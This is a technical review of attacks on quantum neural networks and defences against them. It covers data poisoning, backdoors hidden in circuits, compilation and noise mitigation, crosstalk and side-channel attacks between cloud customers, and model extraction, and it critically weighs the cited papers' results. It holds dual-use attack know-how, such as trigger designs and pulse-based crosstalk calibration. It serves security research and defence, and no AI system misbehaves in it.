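The share of images with each label explains most of this pattern. If half of the 0s get random false labels, the other half are still labelled 0, and each of the three wrong labels covers only about 17%. The right label is still the most common even when 70% of the labels are false. QUID tends to give similar images the same false label, so that label is as common as the right one at 50% and more common at 70%. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%, so an accuracy of 1% means that the model has learned the false labels almost perfectly.

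A fixed swap, such as relabelling half of the 0s as 1s, might therefore do as much damage without using any quantum states, but Kundu and Ghosh compared QUID only with random label flipping.

QUID requires access to the training labels and the encoding circuit, but not to the trainable circuit. Kundu and Ghosh imagine an insider at a cloud provider that receives the whole training set. They acknowledge that users currently send encoded examples one at a time, and the labels can stay on the user's own computer, so a data supplier may be the more likely attacker for now. They say QUID's main limitation is the effort of reconstructing quantum states on hardware, but for plain angle and amplitude encoding, an ordinary computer can calculate the distances between states directly from the features.

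The QUID experiments all ran on simulators. With noise models of two IBM processors, changing half of the labels cut accuracy on digits from 83% to about 10% with QUID and to 72–74% with random flipping. *Quantum Error Propagation* (2024) adapts QUID to quantum support vector machines, another kind of classifier.

QUID did even more damage in Nowmi and colleagues' simulations with ten digits, where models kept 18% to 29% of their clean accuracy after it changed only 30% of the labels. A likely reason is that one class was the farthest from most of the others. Its label would then cover around a third of the training set, compared with 7% for each of the others, and a weak model would learn to predict it for nearly every input.

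### Why ordinary triggers fade

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to train the model on both the real task and the response to the trigger at once. BadNets, a standard attack on classical networks, adds a small bright patch to some training images and labels them all with the attacker's target class. *HarmQ* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this attack on a QNN with four classes of digits. The model gave the target label to only 2.8% of the images with the patch, about as many as its ordinary mistakes would produce.

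The first of their two reasons is that users shrink images to fit them into a few qubits. If software averages a 28-by-28 image down to 4 by 4, each new pixel combines a block of 49 old ones. A 3-by-3-pixel white patch on a black background then becomes a single pixel at 18% brightness, or several fainter ones if it straddles the border between blocks.

The second reason is that a QNN with a shallow circuit computes a Fourier series containing only low frequencies, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a patch with sharp edges needs high ones.

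### Periodic triggers and triggers that change

HarmQ replaces the patch with a wave that covers the whole image. On a grid of H by W cells, it adds

$$\delta(i,j) = A\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi f\,(iW+j)}{HW}\right)$$

to the cell in row i and column j, where A is the strength and f the number of cycles. With f = 1, the upper half of the image gets brighter and the lower half darker. Averaging neighbouring pixels hardly changes such a smooth pattern.

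The attacker only needs to add images to the training set and doesn't need to know the circuit. Zhang and colleagues simulated three circuit designs with eight qubits, amplitude encoding and 10 to 50 layers. They used four classes each of MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, with the images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The trigger worked on 98.8% to 100% of images. Clean accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point and never by much more than three. The attack is meant to poison only a small fraction of the data, but Zhang and colleagues don't state the fraction in their experimental settings, so the results don't show how much access the attack requires.

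The frequency explanation is doubtful. In a QNN's Fourier series, frequency describes how fast the output changes as a feature's value changes, but in HarmQ it describes how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. The models also use amplitude encoding, and their output depends on products of pairs of pixels, regardless of how many trainable layers the circuit has. Zhang and colleagues found that waves of 0.5 to 5 cycles all worked, but they did not test any rapidly varying wave, which the explanation predicts would fail.

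A simpler explanation is that the trigger is large, with a strength of A = 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, its vector has a length of 5.7, about the same as a typical digit's at this image size. Anyone who looked at the training images would probably see the trigger.

If all poisoned images share one trigger, a defender can also look for that pattern. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Q-DIBA, an attack that creates a different trigger for each image. A small classical network generates the triggers, and the attacker trains it together with the QNN. In each training batch, about 80% of the images are clean, 10% carry their own trigger and the target label, and 10% carry a trigger made for a different image and keep their correct label. The QNN thus learns to react to a trigger only when it was made for that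 image.

The generator learns poorly from the QNN's final outputs, because measurement discards much of the information in the quantum state. Q-DIBA therefore averages the states before measurement, separately for images with their own trigger and images with another image's trigger, and increases the distance between the two averages. Without this step, the attack's success rate on digits fell from 98.6% to 66.1%.

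In simulations of models with 10 to 30 layers on the same two datasets, Q-DIBA succeeded on 95% to 98% of digits and 87% to 96% of clothing images. Accuracy on digits without a trigger was 2 to 4 percentage points lower than for an uncorrupted model. When a digit carried a trigger made for another digit, the model gave the right answer at least 92% of the time.

These triggers are much fainter than HarmQ's, changing each pixel by at most 2% of the image's brightness range. For a typical digit, this moves the encoded state by a trace distance of at most about 0.07, so no qubit's average of Z can change by more than about 0.13. Such a small change can flip almost every answer only if the outputs for the right label and the target label were already close. Device noise could easily hide differences of that size. Zhang and colleagues leave tests on hardware to future work.

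Q-DIBA also requires much more access than HarmQ. The attacker has to run the entire training process and read quantum states in the middle of the circuit. Reading those states is easy on a simulator but could require very many measurements on hardware. A company that trains models for its customers would have the necessary access.

### Backdoors in the circuit and its compilation

An attacker can also tamper with the circuit instead of the data. In *QTrojan*, Chu, Jiang and colleagues consider a user who downloads a circuit design and trains it on private data. The design contains extra gates before and after the encoding gates, and the angles of these extra gates depend on a configuration file. Users download this file before each compilation because it holds the machine's latest calibration data.

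With a normal file, the extra gates do nothing. With a tampered one, the first extra gate aligns each qubit with the encoding gate's rotation axis, so the data no longer have any effect. The later gates then move the qubit to a state the attacker chose, and the rest of the circuit receives the same state for every input.

On a simulated IBM device, with images shrunk to 16 features, the backdoor sent every input to the target class, whether the model had to tell apart two digits or four. With a normal file, accuracy was the same as without the backdoor. Training on clean data doesn't remove the extra gates, because training changes only the later part of the circuit.

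The attacker has to control both the circuit design and the configuration file. The attack can't target particular inputs, so a user who checks a few known examples while the tampered file is in use will notice at once. The attack relies on angle encoding, and it failed in Nowmi and colleagues' tests with 10 and 23 classes. A fixed state always leads to the same answer, but that answer depends on training that the attacker doesn't control.

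In *QDoor* (2023), Chu, Chen and colleagues use compilation itself as part of the trigger. Two-qubit gates cause many of the errors on present hardware, so compilers often replace a circuit with a slightly different one that needs fewer of them. In one of the paper's examples, this approximate synthesis cut the number of two-qubit gates from 32 to 16 and raised accuracy on real processors. QDoor trains a model to behave well before this step and badly after it. The attacker minimises

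$$L(f(x),y) + \lambda\sum_k\Big[\alpha L(f(x_t),y) + \beta L(\hat f_k(x_t),y_t)\Big],$$

where f is the original circuit, the $\hat f_k$ are compiled versions of it, $x_t$ is an input with the trigger and $y_t$ is the target label. The first two terms reward correct answers from the original circuit, with or without the trigger. The last rewards the target label from the compiled ones.

*QDoor* describes an attack in which the attacker controls training, publishes the finished model, and has to know roughly how users will compile it. In the tests, 8% of the images carried a trigger that occupied one of eight features. Before compilation, the circuit distinguished 0 from 1 with 96.4% accuracy and never reacted to the trigger. The paper reports that after compilation, the trigger worked on 100% of images on one IBM processor and 93% on another, while accuracy on images without the trigger was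 96% and 95%. With four classes of digits, the trigger's success rate fell to 69% and 63%.

*QDoor* also tested an ordinary backdoor with a trigger in one feature. Before compilation, it worked on 100% of the 0s and 1s, and clean accuracy was 96.7%. On the less noisy processor, the backdoor still worked on every image, but on the noisier one it worked on only 31%. The attackers had added the trigger after shrinking the images, so shrinking couldn't erase it. This suggests that small patches fail more because of image shrinking than because of any limit on frequencies.

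A third trigger is the noise of a particular machine. *QNBAD* (Chu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on zero-noise extrapolation, which runs a circuit at several artificially raised noise levels and uses the results to estimate the noise-free output. If an output is 0.6 at the normal noise level and 0.4 at twice that level, a straight line through the two points gives 0.8 at zero noise. If the attacker raises only the second reading to 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.7.

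QNBAD hides its attack in the trained gate angles, so the circuit contains no suspicious gates and gives normal results in a noiseless simulation. In tests covering four devices and six applications of trainable circuits, the attack increased the error of the corrected result by a factor of 1.7 to 11.7. In one test, a circuit was trained to fail on one IBM machine, and the attack lost most of its effect on two others. The attacker must control training and have a good model of the target machine's noise, but needs no special access to the machine or the compiler.

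Nowmi and colleagues describe how an insider with access to the compilation software could insert gates controlled by a spare qubit, or alter the control pulses, so that the circuit passes tests in simulation but fails on the device. The insider could also steal the circuit. Even a few added gates can do harm. In *Quantum Properties Trojans (QuPTs) for Attacking Quantum Neural Networks*, Bhowmik, Humble and Thapliyal (2025) lowered the accuracy of a two-class quantum neural network by up to 23% by inserting noise and Hadamard gates, which create superpositions.

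| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Who could have it | Where researchers ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUID | Training labels and encoding circuit | Data supplier, insider at a cloud provider | Simulators, some with IBM noise models |
| HarmQ | Ability to add training images | Data supplier, contributor to a public dataset | Simulator |
| Q-DIBA | Control of training | Company that trains models for others | Simulator |
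| QTrojan | Circuit design and configuration file | Publisher of circuits who can also tamper with the file | Simulator with device noise |
| QDoor | Control of training, knowledge of compiler settings | Publisher of trained models | Two IBM processors |
| QNBAD | Control of training, noise model of the device | Publisher of trained parameters | Four devices |

For HarmQ, Q-DIBA and QDoor's backdoor, someone must also submit an input with the trigger once the model is in use.

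### Checking the data

A user with a small set of trusted examples could use QUID's own distance calculation to check for the attack, flagging any training example labelled as the class farthest from it. Kundu and Ghosh didn't test this check, but they found that assigning each encoded state to the nearest class recovered the true label for 92% of digits and 75% of handwritten Japanese characters. They did test SS-DPA, a classical defence that trains several models on different parts of the data and combines their answers. In a noiseless simulation with half of the labels changed, SS-DPA raised accuracy on digits from 44% to 49% but lowered it on letters from 30% to 21%.

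*Q-Detection* (2025) describes a hybrid quantum-classical method for finding poisoned data, including flipped labels and BadNets patches. The method gives less weight to examples whose loss during training looks suspicious. Nowmi and colleagues tested a classical version against the QUID attack. When QUID changed 30% of the labels, the defense raised the accuracy of a ten-layer angle-encoded model from 11% to 26%, still far below the model's 56% without an attack. When QUID changed half of the labels, the defense made no difference.

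In a clean-label backdoor, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so checking labels can't catch the attack. Nowmi and colleagues tested one by Huang and Zhang, which uses a substitute model to find a trigger and adds that trigger only to images of the target class. With 10% of that class altered, the trigger worked on more than 95% of digits for amplitude-encoded models in a noiseless simulation. Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of only 44% for the same approach when they compared it with HarmQ, so success depends heavily on the experimental setup.

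Spectral detection finds the direction in which a trained model's internal representations of its training images vary the most, then scores each image by how far out it lies along that direction. Poisoned images often score high because they share a trigger. But an image with HarmQ's trigger scored 0.098, compared with 0.112 for the untouched image, and one with a Q-DIBA trigger scored 0.101, compared with 0.122 for a clean image.

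Scores for example images don't show what share of the poisoned data a detector would catch, though. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the quantum states in a model with the HarmQ backdoor, and the triggered images formed a separate cluster. A detector that looked for such clusters might therefore catch the triggered images. With Q-DIBA, the user may be unable to run this kind of check, because the attacker runs the training and can withhold the poisoned data.

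### Retraining and testing the finished circuit

Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small clean dataset, requires no knowledge of the trigger. Fifteen passes reduced HarmQ's success on digits from 99.95% to 85%, and twenty passes reduced Q-DIBA's from 97% to 91%. Clean accuracy rose slightly in both cases, so a user who checked only accuracy would think the model had improved. Training from scratch on trusted data would remove any backdoor that exists only in the learned parameters, but then the user gains little from downloading a trained model. Neither approach removes QTrojan's extra gates.

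To detect tampering, the user can compare the circuit with a trusted design, gate by gate. Circuits designed by automated search are harder to check this way because they often have no recognisable structure. Comparing running times doesn't help, since QTrojan's compiled circuit takes exactly as long as the original. For a small circuit, the user can also calculate the unitary matrix before and after compilation. This would expose gates that a dishonest compiler has added, but not QDoor, whose compiled circuit differs from the original by no more than the user has allowed.

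A trustworthy compiler doesn't stop QTrojan or QDoor either. The provider could sign its configuration files so that users can detect the changes QTrojan makes. Users could counter QDoor by compiling more exactly. A backdoor trained for a compilation tolerance of 0.01 worked well on the less noisy IBM processor at tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1, and less well farther outside that range. But more exact compilation adds two-qubit gates, whose errors also lower the accuracy of a model without a backdoor.

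*QDoor* suggests running backdoor detection again after compilation. An existing detector found an ordinary backdoor in an uncompiled QNN within five minutes, but QDoor's backdoor isn't active at that stage. For QNBAD, even the compiled circuit looks normal in a noiseless simulation. The user therefore has to run it on the actual device, with the same error correction as in normal use, and compare the results with known answers or with results from a different machine.

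## What can another customer of the same quantum computer do?

Planting a backdoor in a model requires access to its training data, circuit or compiler, which another customer of the same machine usually doesn't have. But that customer's job may run on qubits next to the victim's, or just before or after the victim's job, and quantum hardware isolates such jobs from each other poorly.

### Do customers share a processor?

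Most attacks by a fellow customer require multi-tenancy, in which circuits from several customers run on one processor at the same time. Ovaskainen, Haghparast and Mikkonen (2025), in *Quantum Software Security Challenges within Shared Quantum Computing Environments*, expect providers to adopt it for profit, because noise limits the size of useful circuits while chips keep growing. A ten-qubit QNN uses about 6% of the qubits on a 156-qubit IBM chip and leaves the rest idle.

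Multi-tenancy is rare for now. *Crosstalk In Contemporary Quantum Devices* (Gicev, Harper and colleagues, 2026) reports that cloud providers still control circuit scheduling and generally don't offer full multi-tenant access. *Buffer-Qubit-Based Quantum Circuit Allocation Method Against Crosstalk Attacks* (2026) describes an exception, the open-source cloud software OQTOPUS, which the University of Osaka uses on its quantum computers. OQTOPUS can place several users' circuits on one chip, and this feature has no protection against crosstalk attacks. The university's use of the software doesn't mean that different users' circuits often run side by side there.

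### How one qubit disturbs another

Crosstalk occurs when an operation on one qubit unintentionally affects others. In superconducting machines, each qubit is an electrical circuit that responds to microwave pulses, and a pulse meant for one qubit can partly drive others. Gicev and colleagues cite an experiment in which this stray drive didn't generally weaken with distance. Qubits that share readout hardware can also distort each other's measurements.

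The frequency of some superconducting qubits depends slightly on whether a neighbouring qubit is 0 or 1, even when no gate is running. If the frequency differs by ζ between the two cases, the neighbour's state changes the qubit's phase by 2πζt over a time t. A difference of 50 kHz, for example, gives 0.31 radians in a microsecond. A Z measurement doesn't detect this phase directly, but later gates can turn it into a change in the result. Newer chips have tunable couplers that can switch off much of this interaction while the qubits are idle.

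A trapped-ion machine holds charged atoms, or ions, in a row and controls them with laser beams. The edge of a beam touches neighbouring ions and slightly rotates their qubit states, which is a form of crosstalk. On machines from the Austrian company AQT, single-qubit rotations cause most of the crosstalk, because two-qubit gates use light tuned slightly away from the frequency at which the ions respond. On superconducting chips, two-qubit gates such as CNOT are a major source. An attacker would therefore repeat CNOT gates on a superconducting chip and single-qubit rotations on an AQT machine.

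### Disturbing a neighbour's circuit

The best-known attack needs only repeated CNOT gates. In 2020, Ash-Saki, Alam and Ghosh ran a three-qubit search algorithm on two five-qubit IBM machines while running CNOTs on neighbouring qubits. According to Ovaskainen and colleagues, a wrong answer became more likely than the right one after about 20 CNOTs on one machine and 25 on the other. The same study also tested an attack on a quantum classifier, and several pairs of attacking qubits lowered its accuracy more than any single pair.

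Measurements on newer chips look much less alarming. Woods and Shyu (2026), in *Toward Secure Multitenant Quantum Computing*, ran pairs of common quantum algorithms side by side on seven IBM processors. They ran each circuit alone before and after the shared runs, to separate crosstalk from drift in the machine. They also added circuits one at a time, until five were running together, and measured how closely one circuit's output matched its output when run alone. On the machine with the largest change, a Nighthawk, the match fell by only 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1.

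These were ordinary circuits, so a deliberate attack could do more damage. Woods and Shyu also compared each shared run with the circuit's own noisy output rather than the correct answer, so if noise had already degraded an output, further damage would barely show.

An attacker can also do harm without crosstalk. On most chips, a two-qubit gate works only between connected qubits, so the compiler inserts SWAP gates to bring distant ones together. A customer who occupies the best-connected qubits forces extra SWAPs into other customers' circuits, and each SWAP adds errors. Ovaskainen and colleagues report that in simulations of a 20-qubit machine, the most effective placement raised the number of SWAPs by a median of 25% and at most 55%.

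*An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks* describes an attempt to disturb a QNN on a 54-qubit superconducting machine made by IQM. The researchers looked for the CNOTs elsewhere on the chip that seemed to disturb the QNN's four qubits most, then ran the QNN on 100 test images. Accuracy was 80% with no attack, 87% with one CNOT, 88% with another, and 75% with both together. The researchers suggest that the single disturbances happened to correct certain mistakes, but with only 100 images, differences of this size could easily be chance.

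### A simulated attack with control pulses

Some providers let customers shape the control pulses that make up each gate, which gives an attacker finer control than a sequence of CNOT gates. Ovaskainen and colleagues describe QubitHammer, an attack that finds the pulse frequency and strength that disturb a victim most. It can work even when a wide gap of unused qubits separates the attacker from the victim.

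In *Pulse-to-Circuit Characterization of Stealthy Crosstalk Attack on Multi-Tenant Superconducting Quantum Hardware*, Shubha and Farheen (2025) simulated three qubits in a row. The attacker controls the first two and the victim has the third. The attacker sends pulses before or after the victim's gates, without knowing what the victim is computing.

In one test, the victim ran a single-qubit QNN that sorted flowers into two classes from their measurements. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 50%, the same as guessing, when the attacker went first, but barely changed when the victim did. In either order, the attack hardly affected another small classifier, which computes whether two bits differ.

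Shubha and Farheen found that the attack's effect hardly changed when the pulse frequency was slightly off, so an attacker wouldn't need perfect calibration. They call the attack stealthy because its errors could pass for calibration drift or random noise, but their simulation contains no noise, so it didn't test this. The version of the attack that is hard to notice did almost no harm to the QNN. Anyone who checked a few known examples would notice the damaging version, because the classifier's answers would be no better than random guesses.

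Shubha and Farheen's defence relies on detecting the damaging version of the attack. They suggest regularly running a "canary" circuit, a simple circuit with a known answer, and resetting the victim's qubit if the answer is wrong. Any pulses after the reset amount to the weaker, victim-first attack.

The gap between the two versions is also hard to reconcile with the paper's equations. The strongest couplings in the study act on the victim's qubit only through X. This QNN starts its qubit at 0, rotates it about the Y axis and measures Z. In such a circuit, a pulse multiplies the average of Z by the same factor whether it comes before or after the rotation. At the coupling strength the paper gives for an earlier test, this factor can't fall below 0.5, so the sign of the average, and therefore the predicted class, shouldn't change. The collapse to 50% therefore needs an independent check, ideally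 on hardware. Shubha and Farheen name IQM's machines as a possible platform because IBM's no longer offer pulse-level access.

### Watching a neighbour

An attacker who only eavesdrops can leave some qubits idle and measure how the victim's gates disturb them. *Coherence Rather Than Error Rate Governs Privacy in Multi-Tenant Quantum Computing* (2026) explains that this works because a stray coupling between two customers' qubits entangles them, so it carries information as well as errors.

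Choudhury and colleagues used such disturbances on IBM machines to identify which circuit a neighbour was running. Gicev and colleagues report that the method picked the right circuit from a collection of 336 with 85.7% accuracy. The attacker needs a list that includes the victim's circuit, which is easier to get if the circuit is a standard design than if a company has built its own.

The attacker may also be able to read the victim's results. In an attack called qubit sensing, the attacker first records how a qubit's measurements shift depending on whether its neighbour is 0 or 1, then compares later measurements with that record. Ovaskainen and colleagues report that this identified a neighbour's value up to 96% of the time. If a QNN picks its label by majority vote over one qubit's shots, that value reveals the label. The attacker has to know exactly which qubits the victim uses. To hide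 the results, the victim can flip some of the output qubits just before measurement and flip the results back in software, which adds one gate per flipped qubit.

Information can also leak between customers who use the computer one after another. Mi and colleagues found that a qubit on IBM's seven-qubit machines could retain traces of its earlier state through as many as 31 resets. Bell and Trügler ran one circuit before a victim's and one after it. From the results, a neural network could identify with about 65% accuracy which of two one-gate circuits the victim had run, compared with 50% for guessing. A QNN with hundreds of gates would be far harder to identify this way.

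### Timing and power

A side channel leaks information through the way a computation physically runs. The simplest is timing, because a circuit with more layers takes longer. Mi and colleagues showed that a neighbour can exploit this without access to the provider's clock. The attacker's qubits, prepared in state 1, can detect when a victim's qubits reset, which reveals roughly how long the victim's circuit ran. Ovaskainen and colleagues report that timing can also identify the processor itself in about ten measurements, so hiding a machine's identity from its customers gives little protection.

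Power use reveals more. Every physical gate needs a pulse from the control electronics. A power trace, which records power over time, shows when each pulse occurred and how strong it was. Rotations about Z are usually missing from the trace because many machines carry them out in software, by shifting the phase of later pulses.

How much an attacker can learn depends on where they measure. In a simulation of an IBM machine, the kill-chain team reconstructed every physical gate of a small two-qubit circuit using a separate trace for each control line. This was much harder with the traces added together, because the same gates on different qubits can produce the same total. Both methods require access to the control electronics, which an insider or someone with access to a machine on a company's own premises could have, but an ordinary cloud customer would not.

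### A multi-stage attack on a trapped-ion machine

In July 2026, the consultancy d-fine, the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, AQT and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published the most complete attempt so far to combine these methods against QNNs. BSI had announced the project on its 2025 web page *Quantum Machine Learning*, which also described the field as having no practical relevance yet.

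The victim circuit was a smaller version of Wendlinger and Tscharke's four-symbol classifier. The team compressed each image to 16 numbers, so four qubits and four layers were enough. Like the original, the circuit encodes each number three times, twice as a rotation about Z and once about Y, for 48 angles in all. In simulation, it classified 87.5% of the test images correctly.

The first stage, reconnaissance, was to work out the circuit's structure from its power trace. The team had no real traces, so they simulated them, with a 10-microsecond pulse for each single-qubit gate and a 200-microsecond pulse for each two-qubit gate. They compared the victim's trace with those of 24 candidate circuits, which had four or eight qubits, two to eight layers and one of three patterns of entangling gates. Comparing running times alone narrowed these to three, all with four qubits and four layers. Comparing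 the full traces then identified the right one. Its distance from the victim's trace was 9.84, compared with 119 and 132 for the other two.

This was an easy test. The traces had no measurement noise, the compiler's optimisation was off, and the right structure was on the list.

**Finding adversarial inputs.** For the second stage, the team ran PGD in simulation. It changed the model's answer for 840 of 1,000 training samples, and accuracy on those 840 fell from 92.4% to 1.07%. Many of them required large changes to the input. Only 63 samples changed answer at a budget of 0.1 per number, and more than half of the 840 needed a budget above 0.5.

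Crosstalk can't produce most of these changes. On AQT's machine, extra Z rotations exist only in software and disturb nothing, so the team let PGD change only the 16 angles in Y rotations. With this restriction, PGD succeeded on 338 (38%) of the 885 samples that the model had classified correctly.

**Producing the change through crosstalk.** The team then had to turn each change of angle into pulses on neighbouring ions. They measured how far a rotation spills over and found that a neighbour turns by about 1% of the intended angle. To shift a victim's angle by Δθ, the attacker therefore rotates the ions on both sides by

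$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta\theta}{2f}, \qquad f \approx 0.01.$$

A shift of 0.5 requires 25 radians on each side. One pulse can supply at most π radians, so the shift takes eight pulses per side, or 16 in total. At the pulse lengths in the team's power model, the 16 pulses together would last about 0.2 milliseconds, as long as a two-qubit gate. Shifting all 16 angles that far could add about 3 milliseconds and nearly double the circuit's running time.

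The team picked 50 of the 338 vulnerable samples at random and ran them on AQT's 12-qubit Ibex machine. The results in the simulator column follow from how they chose the samples.

| Input | Correct in the ideal simulator | Correct on the ion-trap machine |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 (0.64) |
| Adversarial | 0 of 50 | 28 of 50 (0.56) |
| Clean, with crosstalk pulses | Not reported | 34 of 50 (0.68) |

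The crosstalk attack didn't lower accuracy. The model classified two more images correctly with the pulses than without them, a difference well within what chance would produce in 50 samples. Even when the team fed in the adversarial inputs directly, the model classified only four fewer images correctly. The machine's noise had already moved the clean outputs by an average of 0.31 from their simulated values, almost twice the 0.17 shift the attack was meant to cause.

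The team nevertheless counts the crosstalk stage as a success because crosstalk moved the outputs to between the clean and adversarial ones, very slightly nearer the adversarial side. On average, the outputs with crosstalk differed by 0.1236 from the adversarial outputs on the same machine and by 0.1270 from the clean ones. The clean and adversarial outputs differed from each other by 0.1452.

That is weak evidence that the attack steered the model. The gap between 0.1236 and 0.1270 is tiny, and the paper gives no error range for these averages. Ordinary noise might also have the same effect. PGD stopped as soon as an answer changed, so the adversarial outputs probably didn't strongly favor one class, and any disturbance that evened out the clean outputs would have moved them closer to the adversarial ones. Running the same number of pulses at random times would help to separate the two explanations,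 but the comparison didn't include this test. The crosstalk outputs were also farther from the simulator's adversarial outputs (0.2831) than the clean outputs were (0.2745).

The calibration may be part of the problem. The team estimated the spillover from how often a neighbouring ion flipped from 0 to 1. That frequency gives the size of the stray rotation but not its axis, because a rotation about X flips the ion as often as an equal rotation about Y. If the stray light turned the ions about a different axis from the one the team assumed, the pulses would have added errors without reproducing the adversarial input.

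A real attacker would also need full access to the trained model, a circuit running alongside the victim's, and exact knowledge of when each of the victim's gates runs. The machine executes gates one after another, so the provider's scheduler would have to place the attacker's pulses between the victim's gates at the right moments.

The first stage doesn't supply all of this information. A power trace can reveal the circuit's structure, and the team reports that it can also reveal the weights in Y rotations, but not those in Z rotations, which carry two-thirds of the encoding angles here. An attacker close enough to the control electronics to record the trace might find it easier to tamper with the pulses directly.

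One part of the experiment did work well on the real machine. The team applied ten identical rotations to each of four ions and measured the five ions around them. They correctly identified the rotation angle as π/2 by comparing the disturbance they measured with the disturbance caused by nine known angles. The test shows that neighbours on an ion-trap machine can leak information through crosstalk, although the attacker already knew everything about the circuit except the angle.

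### Keeping customers apart

The surest defence against an attack by a customer whose job runs at the same time is to give each customer the whole processor. This leaves hardware idle. If ten small QNNs could share a chip, running them one at a time would take up to ten times as much machine time. Exclusive use also doesn't erase traces of the previous job, so the provider still has to reset the qubits thoroughly. Mi and colleagues proposed resetting the qubits a random number of times and adding idle time to hide that number. Their method left less information behind than IBM's system-wide reset and was 300 times faster.

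Providers that do share a chip among customers can leave unused "buffer" qubits between circuits. Ash-Saki and colleagues found that this weakened their CNOT attack, but buffers use up qubits quickly. A two-by-two block of qubits on a square grid has eight direct neighbours, and a buffer two qubits deep takes 20, though adjacent circuits can share some of them. Buffers also offer little protection against QubitHammer, so a provider that relies on them would have to restrict access to control pulses, which some legitimate users need.

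On neutral-atom machines, which hold uncharged atoms in place with light, the provider can move a customer's atoms away from a neighbour's. Sharma, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this only in simulation, in *Evaluation of Noise and Crosstalk in Neutral Atom Quantum Computers*. When two small computations ran 5 micrometres apart, the victim's results scored 0.882 out of 1 for similarity to an undisturbed run. Moving the victim's atoms away in two steps of 4 micrometres raised the score to 0.995, but the moves take time.

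A scheduler can also avoid pairing circuits that interfere strongly with each other. Woods and Shyu propose measuring how strongly each type of circuit disturbs the others, then choosing combinations with the least total interference. The measurements use machine time and don't always carry over to other chips. Interference patterns were similar among processors of the same revision but had almost nothing in common between the oldest Heron and the Nighthawk, although the team ran only two trials on the Nighthawk. Within a circuit, a compiler can keep gates that disturb each other from running at the same time, but this makes the circuit longer and gives the qubits more time to lose their state.

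Some defences try to detect the attacker. One "antivirus" program searches submitted circuits for known attack patterns. In its developers' tests, it caught every malicious circuit and wrongly flagged one harmless one, but it took about 250 seconds per circuit on an ordinary processor. Training a QNN can involve thousands of circuits, so the provider would need to check their common structure once instead of scanning each one. Another method, by Kang and colleagues, uses spare qubits to detect crosstalk and discards any shots in which they detect it. If that removes a fifth of the shots, the customer needs to run 25% more to get the same number of usable results.

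The kill-chain team lists three defenses against power analysis: decoy pulses, random variations in power, and electronics that draw constant power whether or not a gate is running. Decoys lengthen the computation on a machine that runs its gates in sequence. The victim's 16 two-qubit gates take about 3.2 milliseconds in the team's model, so each two-qubit decoy would add about 6% to that time and create more opportunities for error. Constant power needs no extra gates, but it requires redesigned electronics and wastes energy.

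Constant power also doesn't hide a circuit's running time unless the electronics keep drawing that power after the circuit ends. To make a four-layer circuit look as long as an eight-layer one, the provider would have to keep the machine occupied for about twice as long as the shorter circuit needs.

Customers currently have little information for judging these trade-offs. Providers publish error rates, but the 2026 privacy paper argues that they should also publish how much information leaks between neighbouring parts of a chip, so that customers can estimate the risk before submitting a circuit.

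## What can be stolen from a model or its training data?

A customer who shares a chip with a QNN can learn a running time, a label or a gate angle. Someone who can query the model can get much more by training a copy on its outputs. The company that runs the processor receives the circuit itself. Training data can also leak, either through the finished model's outputs or the gradients that participants exchange when they train a model together.

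### Copying a model through its answers

In a model extraction attack, the attacker trains a substitute model on a cloud service's answers, as in a transfer attack. Here the attacker wants the copy itself, either to use without paying for queries or to sell.

Some QNNs would be easy to copy if the service returned exact averages. An amplitude-encoded model with eight features has only 36 weights for each output, one for each product of two features, so an attacker could use 36 well-chosen queries to learn to predict that output for any input. With 256 pixels, the attacker would need 32,896 queries. Shot noise and device errors make the returned averages inexact, so attackers send more queries and fit a model to the answers.

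*QuantumLeak* (Fu, Yang and Chu, 2024) describes an attack on a four-qubit QNN running on IBM's 27-qubit Auckland processor. Software reduced each image to eight numbers, and the model then sorted the images into two classes. The attacker saw the raw probabilities but not the circuit. Because the machine's answers are noisy, Fu and colleagues queried 6,000 images three times, at eight-hour intervals. (Their description of the dataset gives a maximum of 3,000 images.) They then trained several small QNNs on random samples of the answers and took a majority vote. Their loss function grew with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, which gave badly wrong answers less influence.

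The table shows accuracy in percent. CloudLeak is an earlier attack designed for classical networks.

| Task | Victim, simulated | Victim, on the device | CloudLeak copy | QuantumLeak copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 89.6 | 86.2 | 79.4 | 86.8 |
| 2 or 3 | 84.2 | 81.4 | 76.5 | 81.5 |
| T-shirt or trousers | 77.0 | 75.5 | 70.1 | 75.7 |
| Pullover or dress | 76.9 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 75.8 |

Device noise made CloudLeak's copies 3 to 6.5 percentage points less accurate than its copies of a noiseless victim. QuantumLeak's copies were about as accurate as the noisy service they copied. With 500 test images, a difference of less than a point is not meaningful. QuantumLeak's copies had the same circuit design as the victim, which Fu and colleagues had put on the attacker's list of candidates. They argue that a real attacker could easily find the right design too, since most QNNs follow a few standard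 ones.

A copied model can be as accurate as the original and still give different answers. On the first task, two models with these accuracies could agree on anywhere from 73% to 99% of the images, and Fu and colleagues don't report the agreement. An accurate copy is enough for someone who wants free predictions, but preparing adversarial examples requires a copy that makes mistakes similar to the original's.

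Kundu, Kundu and Ghosh (2024), in *Evaluating Efficacy of Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses on Quantum Neural Networks*, tested a less demanding attack in simulations with artificial noise. They used 700 queries and no images like those the victim model was trained on. To copy a model that classified four digits, they sent it a mixture of images of clothing, Japanese characters and letters. When the service returned the probabilities of all four classes, the copies averaged 98% of the victim's accuracy. Queries made of random numbers worked much less well.

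In one comparison, a copy without entangling gates did better than a copy with the most complex circuit. An ordinary computer can simulate a circuit without entangling gates one qubit at a time, so an attacker may not need quantum hardware to run what they have stolen.

Later attacks deal with noise more directly. *Quantum Neural Network Extraction Attack via Split Co-Teaching* (2024) ran 3,000 image queries five times over 24 hours on another IBM processor. Co-teaching, a classical method for learning from unreliable labels, made the copies 1.8% more accurate than QuantumLeak's even before it was adapted to QNNs. *CopyQNN* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cleans the recorded answers before training to cope with noise that changes over time.

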